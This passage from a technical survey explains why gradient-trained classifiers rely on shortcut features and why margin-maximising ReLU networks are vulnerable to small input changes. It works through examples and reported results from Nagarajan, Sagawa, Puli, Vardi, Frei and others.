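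|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stable feature and noise | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shortest of all | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

Because the shortcut feature is large, the classifier can use it with a small weight. A score of 1 from the shortcut adds 0.01 to ‖w‖², while the same score from the stable feature adds 1. A classifier that relies on the shortcut must also memorise the five exceptions, but this adds only about 0.07.

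The classifier w gives no weight to the noise in a new point. If the point's shortcut agrees with the label, the point scores 0.09 + 0.80 = 0.89. If the shortcut is reversed, the point scores 0.09 − 0.80 = −0.71 and is misclassified. The error rate is therefore 5% on data from the same source, but it rises to 95% if the shortcut disagrees with the label in 95% of cases. A classifier that used only the stable feature would make no mistakes in either case.

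Without the noise directions, the ordinary points require a + u ≥ 1 and the exceptions require a − u ≥ 1. Adding the two gives a ≥ 1, so the minimum-norm solution is a = 1 and u = 0, which gives the shortcut no weight. The failure requires both a shortcut that works with a small weight and a way to memorise the exceptions with small weights.

The exceptions do not have to be very rare for this to happen. With 100 training points, the classifier gets reversed points wrong whenever 28 or fewer of the training points are exceptions. If 5% of the points remain exceptions as the training set grows, and each new point brings its own noise, the classifier starts to get reversed points right at about 940 training points. By then, memorising the exceptions would take a larger weight norm, while the norm needed to use the stable feature stays the same. The perceptron mistake bound is consistent with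 the failure at 100 points. The inputs have a squared length of 301 and the stable feature separates them with a margin of 1, so the bound is 301 mistakes, which gives no guarantee for 100 examples.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on a photo's background even when the object fully determines the label. They began with a noiseless dataset of the four points (±1, ±B), where the label is the first coordinate. The max-margin classifier ignores the second coordinate however strongly it correlates with the label, so this dataset cannot explain the failures seen in practice.

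They then looked for another cause of shortcut reliance, using tasks that rule out the usual explanations. In these tasks, the stable features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut takes only two values, is independent of the stable features given the label, and occupies its own coordinate.

The missing ingredient is that real data become harder to fit as the training set grows. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the shortest weight vector that separates the classes without the shortcut gets longer with every increase in the number of examples. Let ‖w_all‖ be its length for the whole training set and ‖w_min‖ its length for the exceptions alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two a geometric skew. If the gap is large, it is cheaper to fit the majority through the shortcut and spend the remaining weight on the few exceptions.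 Their proof shows that, when the skew is large enough, the shortcut contributes at least

u ≥ 1 − 2√(‖w_min‖²/‖w_all‖² + 1/(4B²‖w_all‖²))

to the score of an ordinary point. In the example above, ‖w_min‖ is 0.16 and ‖w_all‖ is 0.58, so the bound is 0.43, compared with the true value of 0.80. They also proved an upper bound of ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1, which goes to zero as the skew disappears. They did not explain why the lengths grow, though they suspect that larger training sets contain more of the rare and difficult examples.

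The same reasoning guided Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments with neural networks. They added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with a colour that matched the class only in training. A ResNet lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the colour no longer matched. They also tinted most photos of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and label. Accuracy still fell by at least about 20 points on photos that were all tinted green. They traced this drop to a visually imperceptible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

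### When a larger model does worse

If a model can rely on the shortcut because it memorises the exceptions, a model with more room to memorise should rely on it more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found this on two image datasets in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. They gave the rare groups more weight in the loss, so that every group counted equally, and measured the error rate on the worst group.

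On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wider networks fitted every training example and had a lower average error, but they misclassified more than 60% of the worst group. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data had at least 42.4%. Simulations supported the memorisation explanation. Increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise, or when they made all groups equally large.

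Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with one stable feature, one shortcut and many noise coordinates. Unlike in the worked example, the stable feature is itself noisy, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise a constant fraction of the examples, while one that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and there are enough noise coordinates, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In one case with exceptions this rare, unlimited data and no noise coordinates, training with reweighted groups keeps that error below one quarter. The theorem also requires at least 100 exceptions, so it applies only to training sets of more than 200,000 examples, though the effect appears in experiments under much milder conditions.

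Reweighting fails because the max-margin direction depends only on where the points are. In the worked example, multiplying the loss of the five exceptions by 19 eventually leads to the same classifier. Removing ordinary points does change the direction. If we keep the five exceptions and only five ordinary points, the shortest solution has u = 0 and a = 0.048. This classifier memorises almost everything but still gets every new point right, by a small margin.

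Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in CelebA by discarding 96.6% of the training data. A large network trained on the remaining data had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The narrow network trained on all the data had about the same average error, 11.3%, but a much higher worst-group error. But the balancing method requires knowing the shortcut and labelling every training example by group.

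### Shortcut weight left over from early training

Even where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach it. Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew. For the four points (±1, ±1), with the shortcut agreeing with the label in 95% of the examples, gradient flow on the exponential loss has an exact solution. Starting from zero, the weights at time t are

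stable: ½[log(1 + 1.9t) + log(1 + 0.1t)]

shortcut: ½[log(1 + 1.9t) − log(1 + 0.1t)].

| Time t | Weight on stable feature | Weight on shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 10³ | 6.1 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 10⁶ | 13.0 | 1.47 | 0.11 |
| 10¹² | 26.8 | 1.47 | 0.05 |

At the start of training, all examples have the same influence, so the weight on the shortcut grows in proportion to the shortcut's correlation with the label. This weight never decreases, and its share shrinks only because the weight on the stable feature keeps growing logarithmically. For the wider class of tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the shortcut weight to the stable weight falls like 1/log t, with a factor that increases with the correlation.

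The leftover weight does less harm here than geometric skew does. A reversed point has the score log(1 + 0.1t), which is always positive, so the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier fails only if the shortcut is also stronger at test time than in training, by a factor of about four at t = 10³.

To separate the two effects in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with equal numbers of ordinary examples and exceptions, then repeated the ordinary ones until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The repetition added no new points, so it left the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the unequal version still relied more on the shortcut, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

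Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) describe a related effect of the logistic loss in *Gradient Starvation*. Once a strong feature gives an example a high score, that example hardly affects the weights any more, so the network has little chance to learn the example's other features. In their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second.

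They proved that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof uses the linear approximation of a very wide network, with weight decay, and assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to one example. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores. This discourages large scores, so examples continue to contribute to the gradient.

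They tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images and 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. However, they chose every method's settings for the digits using the test data, and they tuned four extra settings for CelebA.

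### A perfect stable feature and fewer weights than examples

In the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, the shortcut carries information that the noisy stable feature lacks, and the model has more weights than examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed both conditions in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples, each with 300 coordinates. The first coordinate is a shortcut of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, the second is the label itself, and the rest are standard Gaussian noise.

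After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about 10⁻⁹ and the classifier labelled every training example correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not, which is worse than guessing. When the shortcut agreed with the label on only 10% of examples, overall accuracy was below 40%. The accuracy of a two-layer network with 200 hidden units also stayed below 50%.

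The explanation is the same as in the worked example, except that the noise vectors are no longer exactly orthogonal. Puli and colleagues build a classifier whose weights combine the shortcut with the sum of the k exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. In d dimensions, adding these vectors raises the score of every exception in proportion to d, but changes the scores of the other examples only in proportion to √(kd). If d is large compared with k, the classifier can fit the exceptions and still classify the other examples correctly.

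Suppose k of the n examples are exceptions and each example has d coordinates. They proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), and the shortcut is large enough. These conditions can hold even when d is smaller than n. But the proof needs C₁ to be in the thousands, so the exceptions must be far rarer than in the experiment, where k is about 100 and d is only 300. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the failure occurs at ordinary sizes.

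Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut reliance to the preference for large margins, which requires every score to be at least 1 but lets some be much higher than others. They propose aiming for equal scores instead. They proved that a classifier uses only the stable feature if it gives every training example exactly the same score for the correct label and there are fewer coordinates than examples. Using the shortcut would raise some scores and lower others, and there are too few noise coordinates to even them out.

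The condition on the number of coordinates matters, as the worked example shows. Each point there has its own noise direction, so the shortest classifier gives all 100 points a score of exactly 1 and still gets reversed points wrong. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that with more weights than examples, many classifiers have equal scores, and another criterion is needed to choose among them.

They tested four losses that favour equal scores. One is spectral decoupling, and marg-log is similar except that its penalty grows only logarithmically in the squared score. σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a chosen score and then its mirror image, so it penalises higher scores. σ-damp replaces each score s with s/(1 + e^(s/T)) and then applies the logistic loss. The resulting loss is lowest at s = 1.28T. On the linear task, all four reached or came close to 100% accuracy with the shortcut reversed.

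For the image and text datasets, Puli and colleagues compared the losses with two methods that train in two stages. Just Train Twice gives more weight to the examples a first network got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first network to guess the groups, then trains a second to give examples with the same label similar representations. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. The first number in each cell is for settings chosen with group labels on the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without them.

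| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
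| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

The new losses did better than the ordinary loss in every column, and their advantage over the two-stage methods was clearest without group labels. These networks have far more weights than training examples, so the theorem about equal scores does not explain the improvement.

The theory of gradient starvation also does not explain why spectral decoupling works on the linear task. The theory requires training examples to be almost orthogonal, but Puli and colleagues point out that in this task two examples with the same label and the same shortcut have an inner product of about 101.

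### Is the margin to blame?

The worked example suggests that large margins are only part of the cause. The shortest separator there gives every training point a score of 1, so it is also the shortest exact fit to the labels. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, reaches that fit. It therefore learns the same classifier and fails on the same points, even though the squared error does not reward large scores.

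*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) makes this objection in general form. It analyses linear networks trained with the squared error on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters marked by the shortcut. If the cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1, the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data gets a weight of size π/(s + π), where s is the average variance within the clusters. With s = 0.25, a cluster with 95% of the data gets 0.79 and one with 5% gets 0.17. With s = 0.001, both get nearly 1. The imbalance comes from the spread within the clusters, which has the same role as the noise directions. Lim and colleagues also show that the imbalance can persist when a penalty such as spectral decoupling controls the margin, and conclude that the max-margin bias is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

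Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reach a similar conclusion for linear regression where the label depends on the stable features plus random noise. With at least as many examples as coordinates and no penalty on the weights, least squares does not rely on the shortcut on average, and its reliance in a single fit is close to zero when there are many more examples than coordinates. Adding a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, makes the model rely on the shortcut. For example, with unlimited data, a stable feature and a shortcut of equal size with a correlation of 0.9 get weights of 1 and 0 without a penalty, and 0.725 and 0.225 with a penalty of 0.1. This happens because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squares.

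Extra weights can have the same effect as a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a model with many random features behaves like ridge regression with a larger penalty. The expression for ‖w‖² in the worked example already has this form. It adds the squared weights of the two real features to 1/200 of the squared errors those features leave for the noise to correct, and it no longer contains the noise directions.

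### Better tuning or better data

Careful tuning gives ordinary training part of the improvement that the special losses provide. On CelebA, using a ResNet-50, Pezeshki and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% for ordinary training, while Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with the same architecture by tuning the learning rate and weight decay. Against the tuned baseline, the advantage of spectral decoupling shrinks from 43 percentage points to 9, which is about as much as the results of ordinary training varied between runs. Puli and colleagues argue that high learning rates and strong weight decay work because they keep the scores from growing. The best checkpoint, after 13 passes through the data, had a loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and the exceptions. Ordinary training was also much harder to tune. Only two of the eight combinations they tried brought its worst-group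 accuracy above 60%, while each special loss stayed above 70% in all eight.

Tuning also has to use the right metric. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the ridge penalty with the lowest test loss on ordinary data lies in a range where a larger penalty means more reliance on the shortcut. Choosing the penalty by ordinary validation therefore means accepting some of that reliance. Weight decay did not solve the linear task of Puli and colleagues either. With 800 coordinates, a penalty of 10⁻⁸ raised accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed to about 50%, and larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. On CelebA, choosing settings without group labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 15 percentage points.

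Better data can eliminate the advantage of relying on a shortcut, as the balanced subset of CelebA did, but someone has to identify the groups first. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) presents a new method that has the highest worst-group accuracy in its comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA, but that comparison uses group labels both to train models and to choose checkpoints.

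Deep Feature Reweighting needs fewer such labels because it retrains only the last layer on balanced data. It works only if the hidden layers have already learned the stable feature, while Just Train Twice works only if the first network learns the shortcut before the stable feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that both assumptions lack theoretical support. The length of the first stage also seems to matter. In *Corner Cases* (2025), which tests image classifiers on objects of unusual size and position, Deep Feature Reweighting did best when the first network had trained for 20 epochs.

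## Small input changes that fool margin-maximising networks

A classifier that does well on ordinary data can still fail when someone alters an input slightly, in a direction chosen to change the prediction. Szegedy et al. reported in 2013 that image networks are very vulnerable to such changes, even ones that people can hardly see. In a linear classifier, a large margin protects against these changes because it keeps the boundary far from the data. In a ReLU network, it can give little protection, because training increases the normalised margin, which can be large even when the boundary is close to the data.

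### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the normalised margin equals the length of the smallest change that alters a prediction on the training set. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use a result from robust optimisation to extend this to other ways of measuring the change. They show that each optimiser maximises the smallest change needed under a different measure: Euclidean length for gradient descent, the sum of absolute coordinates for sign descent, and the largest absolute coordinate for coordinate descent.

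For the pair (2, 1) and (−2, −1) from the section on optimisers, the classifier found by coordinate descent withstands an attacker's changes of up to 2.00 in both coordinates at once, compared with 1.67 for gradient descent and 1.50 for sign descent. Adam behaves much like sign descent, so it would give the least protection on this pair.

Even the best linear classifier can be easy to fool when its input has many coordinates, because tiny changes to each one add up (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the weight vector w has length 1, and changing every input coordinate by 0.01 can shift the score by 1. One remedy is adversarial training. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for linear classifiers and changes limited per coordinate, adversarial training approaches the max-margin direction for the altered data. An earlier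 proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

### How a ReLU network can have a large margin and a close boundary

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training inputs of length √d, one along each coordinate axis. Half of the inputs are labelled positive. With d = 10,000, each input has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart.

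They compare two networks with one hidden unit per input. In the first, the unit for input xᵢ computes max(0, 2(xᵢ·x)/d − 1), so its bias keeps its output at zero unless xᵢ·x exceeds d/2. The second has no biases, and its units compute max(0, (xᵢ·x)/d). We can add a third network with only two units, one for each class, where each unit's weight vector is the sum of its class's inputs divided by d. All three networks classify every training input correctly, with a score of magnitude exactly 1. The table gives their margins after balancing the two layers, which does not change the functions they compute.

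| Network | Normalised margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per input, with biases | 0.00005 | 50 |
| One unit per input, no biases | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no biases | 0.35 | 1.0 |

The network with the smallest normalised margin is by far the hardest to fool. Its biases add to the size of the weights, which lowers the normalised margin, but they also keep each unit switched off near every input but its own. Without biases, every input lies exactly on the threshold of the other 9,999 units, so a small step from a positive input towards all the negative inputs turns on 5,000 negative units. Each contributes very little, but together they outweigh the single positive unit. A step of length 2.8 is enough to move the score from 1 to −1.

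### Vulnerability at every KKT point

Gradient flow on a homogeneous network that has fitted its data converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. Vardi and colleagues proved that on nearly orthogonal data, every such point of a two-layer ReLU network is easy to fool. They assume m training inputs of length √d, with each label on at least a fraction c of them. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs, the number of examples must satisfy

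m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Under these conditions, subtracting a single vector z from the positive inputs and adding it to the negative ones changes every prediction on the training set. The vector is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)). The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training fits the data. Since z depends only on the training data, the same z changes the predictions of every such network that gradient flow could reach.

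A much more robust network exists for the same data. If no inner product between two different inputs exceeds qd in absolute value, for some q below 1, a network with one unit per example withstands changes of size up to (1 − q)√d/4. So if the inputs are orthogonal and m is proportional to d, the trained network fails under changes of constant size, while the more robust network withstands changes of size proportional to √d.

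The proof uses the KKT formula for a unit's weights from the section on linear boundaries. In that formula, positive units add positive examples and subtract negative ones, and negative units do the opposite. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, z has a nonnegative inner product with every positive unit and a nonpositive one with every negative unit. The argument for a positive example has three steps.

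1. The example has a score of exactly 1, as do all the others in the training set.
2. Subtracting z cannot increase the input to any positive unit.
3. Subtracting z increases the inputs to the negative units. The first part of the change brings any negative inputs up to zero, and the rest lowers the score by at least 2.

For random inputs with 10,000 coordinates, the limit on m allows only about a dozen examples. With that many examples, √(d/m) is about 29, more than the roughly 24 that the robust network is guaranteed to withstand. For random data, the theorem therefore shows a difference only in much higher dimensions.

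The effect seems to extend beyond the theorem's conditions. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with d coordinates, for d from 100 to 1,000, and up to d^1.5 examples, far more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest. Moving these inputs a distance much smaller than √d along one shared direction changed the prediction for all of them. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 units. But the labels were random, so the experiment could not test whether networks that generalise are also vulnerable.

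### Low test error and vulnerability together

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that the same KKT conditions can imply both good generalisation and vulnerability to small input changes. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ ≤ 1. With about k(ln d)² training examples, which is enough to include every cluster, every KKT point has low test error with high probability, however wide the network is.

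Yet a single change, of length at most of order √(d/(c²k)), alters the prediction for almost every new example when applied to it, where c is the smaller class's share of the k clusters. The cluster centres lie about √(2d) apart, and a network with one unit per cluster withstands changes of length √d/8. As k grows, the change that fools the network shrinks relative to the distance between centres, in proportion to 1/√k.

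Both results come from how the units combine the clusters. Together, the positive units have components of similar size along all the positive centres, and the negative units do the same along the negative centres. A new example from one cluster has a large inner product with its own centre and small ones with the others, so the network classifies it correctly. But a change with a small component along every centre affects the score through all k of them at once.

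A linear classifier has the same weakness. If w is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d, a typical example has a score of about 1. The length of w is √(k/d), so the example is only about √(d/k) from the boundary. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU network remains sensitive to all k directions in much the same way, although it could use a bent boundary instead. Their assumptions make the data linearly separable, so here too a simple classifier has a low test error, but a more complex one would be much more robust.

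The same training data are enough to learn a more robust classifier. If the clusters are very tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, also has a low test error and withstands input changes of order √d. Shah and colleagues linked small fooling changes to networks that use only the simplest feature, but the network here uses every cluster and is vulnerable because it adds them together.

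The theorem applies only in very high dimensions. With σ = 1 and exactly orthogonal centres, its conditions require about 1.4 million coordinates for two clusters, though tighter clusters require fewer. With equal numbers of positive and negative clusters, the bound on the size of the change that fools the network drops below √d/8 only when there are more than 256 clusters, and that calculation ignores an unknown constant.

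### Feature averaging

The KKT argument does not determine which function the network learns. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that with small starting weights, all the positive units turn towards the average of the positive centres and the negative units towards the average of the negative ones. If the K centres are orthogonal and have length 1, such a network withstands changes slightly shorter than 1/√K but fails under slightly longer ones.

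Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this conjecture in *Feature Averaging*, for gradient descent with a finite number of steps. They train only the first layer, starting from very small weights, whereas Min and Vidal train both layers. Every hidden unit's weights come close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. The network then classifies almost all new examples correctly, but almost none after input changes of order √(d/k).

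This proof does not require infinite training time, as the KKT results do, but its other conditions are very strict. The centres must be exactly orthogonal, d must be at least of order k¹⁰, and the number of examples must be at least of order k⁷. For ten clusters, ignoring constants, that means ten billion coordinates and ten million examples. The units also averaged the clusters in an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 examples, so the proof's conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

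Li and colleagues also showed that more detailed labels can prevent averaging. They trained a network to predict which cluster an example belongs to, then used its output to predict the original two classes. They proved that each unit learns a single cluster and that the resulting classifier withstands input changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The labels alone do not guarantee this, because another network can predict the clusters almost perfectly and still be easy to fool. The result again depends on which network gradient descent finds.

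They tested this with ResNet-18 on MNIST, separating even from odd digits, and on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two groups of five. On both, networks trained with all ten labels were more accurate on altered images than networks trained with two. This is encouraging evidence from deep networks, although the extra labels could also help in ways unrelated to averaging. The method also requires someone to know the subgroups and label them.

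### An activation that keeps the clusters apart

Min and Vidal proposed a change to the activation function that needs no extra labels. In their polynomial ReLU, a unit with input weights w and output weight v contributes

v·max(0, w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1).

For p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. The unit therefore responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from w.

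This changes the directions that units take during early alignment. Suppose a positive unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two orthogonal positive centres. With the ordinary ReLU, both centres pull on it equally, so it turns towards their average. In general, the pulls are proportional to the cosines raised to the power p − 1. With p = 2 they are 0.8 and 0.6, which leaves the direction unchanged. With p = 3 they are 0.64 and 0.36, so the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

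If the clusters are tight enough, a network with one such unit per cluster and p of at least 2 withstands changes of up to about √2/2 (0.71). This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could withstand larger changes. For 100 clusters, the averaging network withstands changes of only about 0.1.

Min and Vidal's 2024 theorem covers only the early phase of training and assumes that the training data are the exact cluster centres. Smorodinsky and colleagues credit them with later proving that gradient flow on clustered data finds a robust network with this activation.

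In experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 3 learned the individual centres and were much harder to fool than ReLU networks. Larger values of p also improved robustness on even and odd MNIST digits and on Caltech256 photos, for which a pretrained ResNet-152 supplied the inputs. However, the units in the MNIST network did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement there. If p is too large, most outputs and gradients become tiny and training stalls.

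### Training time and other networks

Gradient descent can take a long time to reach the largest normalised margin, even when that margin also gives the best distance to the boundary. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for the network with two ReLU units from the first section, trained on a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1. Once gradient descent has fitted both points, the boundary approaches its best position, 0. Its position at step t is a fraction whose numerator tends to a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows like log t. If the constant and the step size are both 1, the boundary is about 0.07 away from 0 after a million steps and 0.04 away after a trillion. The delay hardly matters here, since the distance to the nearest point is already 93% of the best possible after a million steps. It matters more when the starting weights put the boundary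 far from 0.

We do not know how far the vulnerability results extend beyond two layers. Cai and colleagues extend the KKT convergence results to many deep networks, but the proofs of vulnerability use the KKT equations of a two-layer ReLU network. Vardi and colleagues ask whether other optimisers might favour robust networks. The KKT results in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* do not settle this, because a network at a KKT point can still have a decision boundary close to the data. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their result still holds when there are too many clusters for any linear classifier to separate.
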